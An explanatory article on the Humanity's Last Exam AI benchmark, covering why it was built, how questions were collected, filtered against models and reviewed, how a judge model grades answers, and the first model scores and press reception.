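# Humanity's Last Exam: the AI benchmark, its 2026 Nature paper and the rise in scores

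## Why a harder test was wanted in 2024

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test for AI language models, with 2,500 questions across more than a hundred academic subjects. Each question has one fixed answer, and specialists wrote them to be too hard for the best models of 2024. Two American organisations, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the test and released it in January 2025. Their paper on it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. "HLE" normally means the 2,500 public questions. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that do well only because their makers have fitted them to the public ones.

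### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The most widely used one in 2024 was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination.

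A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To test a model on MMLU, the tester gives it up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question with its four options, then the word "Answer". The model's choice is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. The score is the percentage of choices that match the answer key.

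Random guessing yields 25%. Unspecialised crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based on strong candidates' results in real exams where available and educated guesses otherwise. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions did no better than chance.

### Saturation

MMLU itself replaced earlier tests. Models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within about a year, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted about as long. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and it lasted about four years. Anthropic's Claude models scored about 77% on it in 2023 and nearly 89% a year later, according to Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024). The *Nature* article reports scores above 90% for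 frontier models, the most capable at the time.

At that level a benchmark is of little use for comparing the best models. If five of them score between 90% and 92%, their order may be luck, and a sixth that is much better has almost no room to score higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Human performance is not part of the definition of saturation. Models can score higher than humans and still differ measurably from one another.

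The same study turns the first condition into a number. Take the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap between them by an estimate of its uncertainty:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of test questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap closes. If a test had as many scored questions as MMLU (14,079), and the best model scored 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index would be about 0.75, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the fifth-best model scored 82% instead, the index would be below 0.01.

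Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends on some debatable settings. For example, the formula uses √n where a textbook standard error would use n, which would make a gap of two points over 14,079 questions quite clear. When the researchers varied such settings, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but most benchmarks moved to a different category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that about half of the benchmarks are saturated.

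MMLU scores also bunch in the low nineties because some official answers are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the test contains errors, with 57% in the virology sample. Some questions were unclear, some had several right options or none, and for some the key gave the wrong letter. A benchmark's noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could expect given the errors in the key. On MMLU, a perfect solver would score about 93.5% if it lost every flawed question, and about 95% if it got a quarter of them right by luck. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a growth curve to the best MMLU scores over the years, and the curve levels off at 94%, about where the errors would put it.

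Errors on this scale can also change how models rank. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on the virology questions as published, but tied for first once Gema and colleagues excluded the flawed ones. In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, which is hard to explain unless they had already been exposed to the answers. Such exposure, whether in training or through a web search, is called contamination, and a test assembled from public web pages was vulnerable to it from the start.

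GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, was meant to be much harder, but models overtook human experts on it sooner. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Specialists who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field got 65%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that frontier models had passed the expert range within roughly a year.

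Testers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimated a score ceiling of 92% for Diamond. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% on GPQA in spring 2026, so fitted ceilings like this one deserve some caution.

The models that outscored GPQA's experts were reasoning models. Developers train these to write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more tokens, and so more computing time, on every question. OpenAI previewed one of the first, o1, in September 2024. Hendrycks told Reuters that o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks".

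### Why the organisers kept to short answers

The organisers responded by collecting harder questions of a familiar type. Every HLE question is closed-ended, meaning it has one short, known answer that a marker can call right or wrong. Some are multiple-choice, but most are exact-match questions, which require the model to produce a short string or number.

The main attraction of questions with fixed answers is that a program can cheaply mark thousands of them from dozens of models by the same rule. A laboratory that repeats the test a year later can compare its result with the earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because free-form writing is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard measure. Exact-match answers need slightly more care, since a model may write a fraction where the answer key has a decimal. For HLE, a second language model, called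 the judge model, decides whether the answer matches the key.

Closed-ended tests cannot include problems that nobody has solved, or problems with many good solutions of differing merit. They also cannot show whether a model picks worthwhile questions. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI developer, made a related complaint when HLE appeared, saying, as The Decoder reported it, that academic benchmarks are easy to create and score, while skill at complex real-world problems is much harder to test.

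The *Nature* article describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a test of structured academic problems, not of open-ended research or creative problem-solving, and adds that a high score alone would not suggest that a model can do research independently. Scale AI's original appeal for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), was less careful. It warned that easy tests no longer separated systems that can pass undergraduate exams from those that can "genuinely contribute to frontier research". A harder exam of the same type can separate stronger systems, but it does not directly measure their ability to contribute to research.

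Models still did poorly on some existing tests in 2024. o1 scored around 21% on one version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, in the same month that it was beating the academic benchmarks. Some researchers thought planning and abstract reasoning were better measures of intelligence. Hendrycks replied, in the Reuters report, that ARC's visual element made it less suitable for language models, and that HLE would also require abstract reasoning. Harder academic questions could not settle this disagreement about what to measure.

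Another option is to get more information from the old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compares pairs of full written solutions by different models to questions they had all answered correctly. These comparisons predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used scores alone. However, comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the performance of the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method would therefore have been a poor substitute for new questions when HLE was being developed.

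Akhtar and colleagues, one of whom worked at Scale AI, found no meaningful difference in saturation between closed-ended and open-ended benchmarks. They count only formats such as multiple choice and true-or-false as closed-ended, so HLE's exact-match questions are closer to their open-ended group. They also found no visible benefit from keeping test sets private, but this is weak evidence because their sample included only four private benchmarks. Expert-made benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age, which favours HLE's approach.

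### The two organisers and their interests

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. It studies large-scale risks from AI, trains researchers and campaigns for safety standards. In May 2023 it published a widely signed statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. To support warnings about future AI, the center needs a way to show what current AI can do. In *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, it said it wanted a harder test because existing ones had become too easy to show how far models were from expert level.

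Hendrycks also had a more personal stake. He was the lead author of MMLU and a co-author of a second widely used test, of competition mathematics, and models had become too capable for either to challenge them. "They're now crushed," he told Reuters. He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and one of the developers whose models the exam would rank. Time describes him as its safety adviser.

Scale AI's interest was commercial. The company, founded in 2016, grew by labelling data, which means having people annotate, write or rate the examples AI models learn from. AI developers are its natural customers. Futurism reported that Scale had raised $1 billion over the summer of 2024, at a valuation of $14 billion. Its research arm publishes rankings of models based on private tests, and Scale paid for the prizes offered to HLE's question writers.

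A public exam that shows where models lack expert knowledge also shows developers what data they might want to buy. The connection is visible on Scale's own page, where an advertisement for help with a "data bottleneck" now appears beneath the call for questions. Nothing suggests that this connection affected individual questions. Meta, which also develops models, has since acquired 49% of Scale.

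### The conversation with Musk and the call for questions

Hendrycks has said that the idea came to him after a conversation with Musk, who thought that existing tests, such as Hendrycks's own MMLU, were too easy. The online encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* cites Kevin Roose's *New York Times* report of 23 January 2025, *When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out*, for this account. The Reuters report of four months earlier mentions Hendrycks's role at xAI but not the conversation. The account is plausible, but it seems to rest on his recollection alone.

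The public part of the project began on 16 September 2024, days after OpenAI previewed o1. The two organisations asked experts everywhere to submit the hardest questions they could devise, and offered prizes and co-authorship for successful submissions. Jeffrey Dastin and Katie Paul of Reuters reported that day that the aim was to find out when expert-level AI has arrived. The organisers wanted at least 1,000 questions by 1 November. "We desperately need harder tests for expert-level models," said Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive.

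The appeal simplified the history a little. The Center for AI Safety wrote that a few years earlier AI systems had done no better than chance on MMLU. That was true of most models in 2020, but the largest GPT-3 scored almost 19 points above chance. The Center also described MMLU as its own work, although the test is older than the organisation and came from researchers at four American universities. These inaccuracies don't weaken the main argument, because scores had risen from 43.9% to about 90% in four years, leaving little room for further improvement.

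*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the finished question set, used "last" to mean that the test would be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, after which testing would have to move on to open-ended work. The organisers still expected AI systems to beat it. Scale AI had written in the original call that future systems would eventually surpass every static benchmark anyone could create.

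## How the questions were written and filtered, September 2024 to January 2025

The organisers collected questions through a website open to anyone. Between the call for questions on 16 September 2024 and the release in January 2025, they logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that would stump a group of AI models. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. The first public version had 3,000 questions, three times the original target, and later removals reduced it to 2,500. The same process also produced a smaller private set. Phan and colleagues give most of these counts, and the figure of 6,000 comes from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of their paper.

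Scale AI counted 70,000 "trial questions" when it announced the results. This is probably the number of attempts, because a contributor could revise a question and test it again. The number of distinct questions would then be well below 70,000.

### What a contributor had to supply

One of the published example questions, which has a numerical answer, is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Hummingbirds have two of these oval bones, one on each side. Each is a sesamoid, a bone that sits inside a tendon as the kneecap does, and it lies in the sheet of tissue that anchors the muscle for lowering the tail.

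Contributors submitted each question with its official answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, the academic subject, and their own name and institution. Exact-match questions needed a short answer that was easy to check, and multiple-choice questions needed at least five options with the right one marked. Everything had to be in clear English.

The Center for AI Safety strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job, or to be doctoral students or above. In its early trials, undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. As a rule of thumb, it said a question was probably too easy for the models if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. Other experts had to accept the answer, and a quick web search should not reveal it. Contributors could reuse questions from exams they had set if those questions were not publicly available.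 The organisers ruled out trick questions and anything on virology or on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

The hummingbird question mostly tests recall. Someone who has read the right work on bird anatomy knows the answer, and reasoning will not help anyone else much. A second published example, about a Roman tombstone, is similar. It gives a line of Palmyrene in Latin letters and asks for a translation. Palmyrene was the Aramaic dialect of Palmyra, a trading city in ancient Syria, and the solver has to know it well enough to tell which letters form names. A translation can be worded in more than one way, so marking this answer takes more judgement than marking a number.

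A question by Marc Roth, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, requires several steps of reasoning but almost no obscure knowledge. It is about graphs, which are networks of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Two numbered counters start at opposite ends of an edge. At each step, one counter, chosen at random, moves to a random point joined by an edge to the other counter's point, which may be the point it is already on. Roth asks which of five classes of graph guarantee that this process settles into one long-run pattern in which every arrangement of the counters is equally likely.

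Every move is as likely as its reverse, so if all arrangements are equally likely, they stay equally likely. The answer depends on whether the counters can get from any arrangement to any other. They cannot if the graph is in separate pieces or if it is bipartite, meaning that its points fall into two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other. In a bipartite graph, each counter always stays in its own group, so the two can never swap places. The right option is therefore the class of connected, non-bipartite graphs. The other four options each include some graphs that are bipartite or in pieces.

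### Prizes and co-authorship

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI set the terms, under which the organisers judged the entries and Scale's employees and current contractors could not win. The judges could reward a question for its quality or for its novelty compared with other entries.

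Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and contributors with more accepted questions were listed higher. Co-authorship probably mattered more than the money to many contributors, since there were only 550 prizes for more than 3,000 accepted questions. Hyunwoo Park of Carnegie Mellon University had 14 questions accepted, 12 in the public set and two in the private set, and won $500 in total. Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a blog post by another contributor, puts the final number of co-authors at just over 1,000.

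Phan and colleagues describe the contributors as mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, but the list of names is more varied than this suggests. Of the five contributors listed first in the paper's current version, who had the most questions accepted, four appear as independent researchers. Other affiliations include a high school, a school of music and a consultancy on mānuka honey and beekeeping. An independent researcher may be a qualified specialist, so affiliations gave the organisers only a rough guide to who was an expert.

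### The test against the models

Before a question could go to a reviewer, the website tested it on several frontier models. Every question went to four models that could read both images and text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions went to two more, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o also acted as the judge model.

An exact-match question qualified only if every model answered it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, because it might have picked the right option by luck.

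That is the rule in the technical sections of both versions of the paper. In their main text, a multiple-choice question passes if the models "on average do worse than random guessing". Scale Labs, the company's research site, gives a third rule, which allows scores up to the level of chance. All three rules give the same result for a text question with five options. The question passes with one correct answer from six models, which is 17% and below the 20% expected from guessing, but fails with two, which is 33%.

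The rules conflict for image questions. One correct answer from four models is 25%, so the question passes under the technical rule and fails under the other two. The rules also conflict for text questions with many options. With ten options, guessing yields 10%, and one correct answer from six models is higher, at about 17%. The technical sections are more specific and name the models, so their rule is more likely the one contributors faced.

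It is also not entirely clear which models attempted each question. Queen Mary University of London's *EECS researchers win prestigious AI benchmark competition*, a news item about Roth and another prize-winner, says that five models attempted each one, but the line-up may have changed during the autumn. OpenAI had only previewed o1 when the call went out, and the version that Phan and colleagues later scored dates from 17 December 2024, more than six weeks after the submission deadline. Some early questions may therefore never have been tried on the full o1.

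The filter was also imperfect, because the automatic marking sometimes rejected a correct answer. The organisers told contributors to submit only questions that met the rule, and asked reviewers to check that the models had answered wrongly. Reviewers had to discard any exact-match question that a model had got right.

Contributors could see how the models answered. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more options. This made lucky guesses rarer, but it also let contributors keep adjusting a question until the models failed, which does not necessarily make the question hard for them.

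### What a filter of this kind lets through

A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so a question may pass because the models were unlucky on the day. Suppose that six models each have a 30% chance of answering an exact-match question correctly, and that their results are independent. The chance that all six fail is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118

or about 12%. If the testers put the surviving questions to the same models again, each model still answers 30% of them correctly. The questions have not become any harder. The filter has only picked out the occasions on which every model missed.

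The multiple-choice rule is more lenient, because it also lets through questions that exactly one model answered correctly. If each model has a probability p of being right, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵

If each model guesses at random among five options, its chance of being right, p, is 0.2. All six models fail about 26% of the time and exactly one succeeds about 39% of the time, so the question passes about 66% of the time. On a retest, each model still gets about 20% of these questions right by guessing.

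| Chance that each model is right | Exact-match question passes | Multiple-choice question passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 89% |
| 20% | 26% | 66% |
| 30% | 12% | 42% |
| 50% | 2% | 11% |

If each model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, a multiple-choice question is more than three times as likely to pass as an exact-match one. Image questions were more likely to pass in both formats because they were tested on only four models. At the same 30% rate, an exact-match image question would pass 24% of the time.

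The filter still removed most of the easier questions. Suppose contributors test 1,000 exact-match questions that no model can answer and 1,000 that each model answers correctly 30% of the time. A model would average 15% on all 2,000. All of the first group and about 118 of the second pass the filter, and a model retested on those questions would average about 3%. A filtered exam should therefore produce low but nonzero scores for the models used in the filtering.

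Unlike the results in this example, real models' results are not independent, because the models learn from much the same text and tend to fail on the same questions. If all six always succeeded or failed together, a question that they get right 30% of the time would pass 70% of the time, not 12%. The true figure would be between the two.

Repeated attempts also make a question more likely to get through. If each attempt has a 12% chance, at least one of five will succeed about 47% of the time. The organisers logged more than five times as many attempts as questions that reached the reviewers, although many of those attempts must have been at questions that their writers abandoned.

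Some models also vary less than others. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at zero the model picks the most probable token every time. For the published scores, Phan and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, but o1 ran only at 1. The idea of a fixed chance on every run therefore suits o1 better than GPT-4o. For models at temperature zero, a change of version can have a similar effect. The organisers scored the GPT-4o version dated 20 November 2024, after the deadline, and it might succeed on questions that an earlier version had failed.

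Phan and colleagues similarly attribute the first scores, all below 10%, to noise in the models' answers. They left the questions in rather than keep retesting and deleting every question that any model happened to get right. They warn that small changes close to zero are not strong evidence of progress. The *Nature* article adds that models scored higher on the multiple-choice questions than on the exact-match ones, as one would expect from the more lenient rule and the chance of guessing.

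*Some Notes on Humanity’s Last Exam*, a contributor's post on the forum LessWrong, suggests reducing the role of guessing by replacing one option, chosen at random, with "none of the above". If a model chose that option, the tester would check whether it could produce the right answer on its own.

The filter also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. Suppose two models can each answer 10% of all possible questions, with no overlap, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. If only the first is used in the filter, it will score zero on the exact-match questions that remain, while the second will score 11%, though the two are equally capable. Real models overlap far more than this, so the actual handicap should be smaller, but a narrow lead for a model that was not used in the filter is still weak evidence that it is more capable.

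There is some evidence that the questions were hard for other models too. Cesare Ardito, a mathematician who had two questions accepted, noted that models had failed them in October, before the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 existed. R1 also had low accuracy on the exam when it came out in January.

### Two rounds of human review

A question that the models got wrong might still be ambiguous, or might confuse them without testing advanced knowledge, so the organisers recruited reviewers with graduate degrees, who picked submissions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and its author could revise it in response. In the second round, the organisers and a smaller group of reviewers, chosen for the quality of their earlier feedback, selected questions for the exam. They could see the first-round reviews.

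Phan and colleagues published the scoring guides for both rounds, which the table below condenses.

| Score | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discard: out of scope, unoriginal, spam or too weak | Discard, for the same reasons |
| 1 | Needs major revision, or too easy | Reviewer unsure; an organiser decides |
| 2 | Needs some revision; borderline difficulty | Still needs minor revision |
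| 3 | Okay: hard enough, but neither graduate-level nor complex | Easy question that models got wrong, or artificially hard |
| 4 | Great: graduate-level or hard enough | Borderline: uninteresting, or at least one model was right |
| 5 | Top-notch | Okay to include |
| 6 | (not used) | Top question in its category |

First-round reviewers could also mark a question "unsure" if they doubted the answer or found the contributor suspicious.

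According to the second guide, a question worth including had usually scored 3 in the first round, which meant that it was hard enough but did not need graduate-level knowledge. The exam could therefore include questions well below the level described in the original call, provided that the models failed them. The instructions to reviewers explicitly allowed some riddles and film or television trivia, and chess problems if they were difficult enough. The organisers wanted expert-level questions and got many, but they did not require every question to be at that level.

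Under the reviewers' rules, requests for a proof or an explanation scored zero, as did questions about what is ethical. Questions about law needed a date, because laws change. According to the instructions, models often got a question right once someone had tidied its mathematical notation or turned an image into text. Some submissions were therefore hard partly because of how they were presented, and reviewers were supposed to remove that difficulty.

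Under the second-round guide, questions lose marks if they are hard only because they need a calculator or a computer program, since the models in the filter had neither. They also lose marks if a simple online search turns up the answer, but the answer may appear in books or research papers. HLE was therefore not limited to unpublished knowledge, and a model that can search the web and read papers has an advantage on it.

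The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes. With one to three reviews for each of 13,000 questions, that comes to between 650 and 3,250 hours of work. Reviewers had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but they did not have to confirm that it was correct if they lacked the background or if solving the problem would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* article mentions no time limit and says only that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

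A reviewer with a biology degree could quickly see that the hummingbird question had one numerical answer and came with a reasoned explanation. To confirm the number, the reviewer would have had to find the anatomical literature or examine a specimen. Checking a hard mathematics problem might take days. The organisers compare the first round to academic peer review, and it did resemble peer review in that contributors improved their questions in response to comments. But it was a weak check on the answers. Whether an answer was right depended mainly on the person who had submitted it, who also stood to gain a prize and coauthorship of the paper. Critics later argued that the model filter made this worse, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong if the official answer was wrong, which helped the faulty question pass.

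### The finished set

Mathematics makes up 41% of the 2,500 public questions left after the review. Biology and medicine account for 11%, and computer science and AI for 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences together, and a mixed group labelled "other" each account for 9%. Chemistry makes up 7% and engineering 4%. Phan and colleagues deliberately emphasised mathematics because they wanted problems that test reasoning useful in many fields.

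Contributors chose the subject labels, and there are more than a hundred. The paper's list of the most common subjects includes classical ballet in the top fifty and puts "Trivia" sixth, ahead of biology and medicine, though both fields also have narrower labels, such as genetics.

About 14% of the questions need an image, and 24% are multiple-choice with at least five options each. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question and got everything else wrong would score at most about 4.8% on average. The score from guessing alone may be slightly higher, because some exact-match answers can also be guessed. The number of tendons that a small bone supports, for example, is unlikely to be large.

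These shares also determine each subject's weight in the overall score. A model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics gains about four points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds less than half a point. Scores for the smaller subjects are imprecise. Engineering has only about 100 questions, so a score of 10% there has a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

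## The first results, January 2025

The organisers released the exam on 23 January 2025 with scores for six AI models, all below 10%. They later published revised scores for the final set of 2,500 questions, with OpenAI's o1 at 8.0% and its GPT-4o at 2.7%.

### From question to mark

The tester gives the model one question at a time, with a standing instruction to reply with an explanation, a final answer and a confidence figure between 0% and 100%, in that order. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so putting the explanation first lets even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, do some work on the problem before it answers. The confidence figure does not affect the score. The organisers use it to measure overconfidence, which was severe in every model they tested.

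The judge model then receives the question, the whole reply and the official answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that the judge for the revised scores was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini dated 31 January 2025. That version did not exist when the organisers announced the first scores, so GPT-4o, the judge during question collection, probably marked those.

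Under its instructions, the judge must not try to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the official one. It outputs "yes" if the reply matches the official answer, or is within a small margin of error for numerical problems, and "no" if the reply is inconsistent, ambiguous or not equivalent.

One of the published chemistry questions shows why comparing text would not be enough. In it, a long, chain-like molecule folds up in three steps. In each of the first two, a string of atoms closes into a ring, and in the third, two parts of the molecule join to form another ring. The answer must give the type of each step in a set notation. By textbook chemistry, it is [8π]-con, [6π]-dis and [4+2]. The 8 and 6 are the numbers of electrons involved, and "con" and "dis" indicate whether the ends of the string rotate in the same direction or in opposite directions.

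Suppose a model replies in words instead, and calls the third step a Diels–Alder reaction, the usual name for a [4+2] cycloaddition. Hardly any of the characters match, but the answer is right. The judge has four fields to fill in, and should do so roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Extracted final answer | Eight-electron conrotatory closure, six-electron disrotatory closure, Diels–Alder reaction |
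| Reasoning | The electron counts and rotations agree, and a Diels–Alder reaction is a [4+2] cycloaddition |
| Correct | Yes |
| Confidence | The model's own figure, or 100 if it gave none |

If the model had answered "[4+2] or [2+2]" for the last step, the judge would have had to mark the answer incorrect because it was ambiguous.

These rules make marking fast and consistent, but they leave the judge to decide how small a "small margin" is. They also require the judge to mark against the official answer, even when that answer is wrong.

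The judge's mistakes matter more when scores are low. GPT-4o answered about 68 of the 2,500 questions correctly and about 2,432 incorrectly. If the judge got 1% of its decisions wrong, it would reject perhaps one of the right answers but accept about 24 of the wrong ones, which would add almost a percentage point to a score of 2.7%.

### The scores and their margins of error

The table gives the revised scores of the main early models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were tested on just the text-only subset, which is roughly 86% of the questions. "High" means o3-mini ran at its highest reasoning-effort setting. The o3-mini score comes from Phan and colleagues, and its margin is calculated with the formula below.

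| Model | Questions | Score | Margin (points) | Right answers, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,500 | 2.7% | ±0.6 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,500 | 4.1% | ±0.8 | 103 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,500 | 4.6% | ±0.8 | 115 |
| o1 | 2,500 | 8.0% | ±1.1 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 2,150 | 8.5% | ±1.2 | 183 |
| o3-mini (high) | about 2,150 | 13.4% | ±1.4 | 288 |

The margins follow from a standard formula, which treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

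1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For o1 this is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,500) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. On a different set of 2,500 questions from the same pool, o1 might therefore have scored anywhere from about 7% to 9%.

A second run on the same questions could vary much less than this margin. If o1 always got the same 200 questions right and the rest wrong, it would score 8.0% every time. The margin also doesn't account for errors in the answer key or any lenient grading by the judge, which would tend to push scores in one direction.

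Gemini 1.5 Pro scored half a point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points, so the results do not show which model was better. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is just as small, and the two models did not attempt the same questions. The 3.4-point lead of o1 over Gemini is too large to attribute to the sample of questions.

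Part of o1's lead may have come from its answers varying more from run to run than the other models' did. This gave it a better chance of getting a question right on the retest after missing it during the filtering. But o1 also did much better than the older models on other academic tests, so some of its lead probably reflected greater ability.

The score for o3-mini stands out more clearly. OpenAI released the model about a week after the exam, so contributors had not used it to filter their questions, though they had used the related models o1 and o1-mini. If the organisers used the same judge for this score, o3-mini marked its own answers. This matters less than it would for essays, because the judge only compares each answer with a fixed key.

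### Why the first figures were higher

The scores announced in January were for the original 3,000 questions. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reported 3.3% for GPT-4o, 9.1% for o1 and, on text questions only, 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1. All three are higher than the revised scores, by between half a percentage point and just over one. The 6.2% it reported for "Gemini" appears to be for a newer model, Gemini Thinking, and so not comparable with the 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

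The main difference is the question set. If the organisers had deleted 500 questions and changed nothing else, o1's right answers would have fallen from about 273 to 200. It would therefore have answered 73 of the deleted questions correctly, or about 15%, nearly twice its rate on the questions that stayed. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 6% on the deleted questions, against 2.7% on the rest. On this assumption, the deleted questions were easier for the models than the others.

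The lower scores are a little surprising if the aim was to remove faulty questions. A model rarely gets credit on a question whose official answer is wrong, so deleting only such questions should have raised the scores slightly. The organisers may also have deleted sound questions that were too easy. The change of judge could also have lowered the scores. If o3-mini was slightly stricter than the first judge, rejecting only about 15 more answers would have lowered GPT-4o's score from 3.3% to 2.7%, and rejecting 28 more would have lowered o1's from 9.1% to 8.0%. In either case, the lower scores do not mean that the models had become worse.

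### Why small differences near zero meant little

The filter was partly responsible for the low scores of the models of late 2024. When some of them began to get a few questions right in the final round of testing, Summer Yue, then director of research at Scale AI, said this could be due to chance.

The *Nature* article warns against reading small changes at this level as progress and says that the models' "true capability floor" on the exam is an open question. For example, if each of the 600 or so multiple-choice questions had five options, random guessing on them alone would earn about 4.8% on the whole exam, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored.

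GPT-4o's result is especially low. Even if all 68 of its right answers had been on multiple-choice questions, it would have got only 11% of those questions right. Random guessing would do better unless the questions had nine or more options on average. The filter probably explains this, because it favoured questions with a wrong option that the models tended to choose. A later model that picked options at random could outscore all three with no more knowledge than they had.

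The models' higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions could raise the overall score considerably. If o1 got 20% of the multiple-choice questions right, for example, they would account for 120 of its 200 right answers. The other 80 would come from the 1,900 exact-match questions, a success rate of about 4%.

The scoring rule also rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the exam's main measure gives no credit for "I don't know". A model that gave that answer to every question would score zero, while one that guessed would usually score a few percent.

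Results by subject are even less reliable when scores are this low. A model that scored 2.7% in every subject would have answered only about three of the roughly 100 engineering questions correctly. Two lucky guesses would raise its engineering score to about 5%, as high as Gemini's score on the whole exam.

### How the release was received

The best-known report on the release was Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article, published the same day. In the opening, reprinted in The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), Roose wrote that readers had a new reason to be nervous about AI because some very clever people were struggling to write tests that it could not pass. According to the subheading, quoted in NextDraft's *Machine Learning Curve*, the exam's creators believed that "we may soon lose the ability" to write tests that are hard enough.

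The exam only partly supported this. In a few months, contributors had written about 13,000 questions that the best models failed. Many needed further work or were unsuitable, but people could clearly still write hard questions in large numbers, and the worry was how long they could keep doing so.

Roose's article also quoted the remark by Elon Musk about MMLU that gave Hendrycks the idea for the exam. "These are undergrad level," Musk complained, according to Hendrycks, whose account Fortune (2025) repeated. "I want things that a world-class expert could do." According to the Star's reprint, Hendrycks, who ran the non-profit, was also an adviser to Scale AI.

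Other coverage made larger claims for the exam. The next day, the technology site eWeek published *Can AI Pass Humanity's Ultimate Intelligence Test?* (Brooks, 2025), a headline that presented the exam as a measure of intelligence in general. The organisers encouraged this in their publicity, and Yue said in Scale AI's announcement that they had built "what might be the ultimate test". Their paper was more careful about what the exam measured.

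The name attracted comment too. VUB, a university in Brussels with several contributors to the exam, wrote a week later that the name was no exaggeration. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, cited a prediction by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that this would very likely be the last general-knowledge benchmark that humans write and score. A language model was already scoring the answers, however. The group also argued, without giving evidence, that people would need AI to write anything harder.

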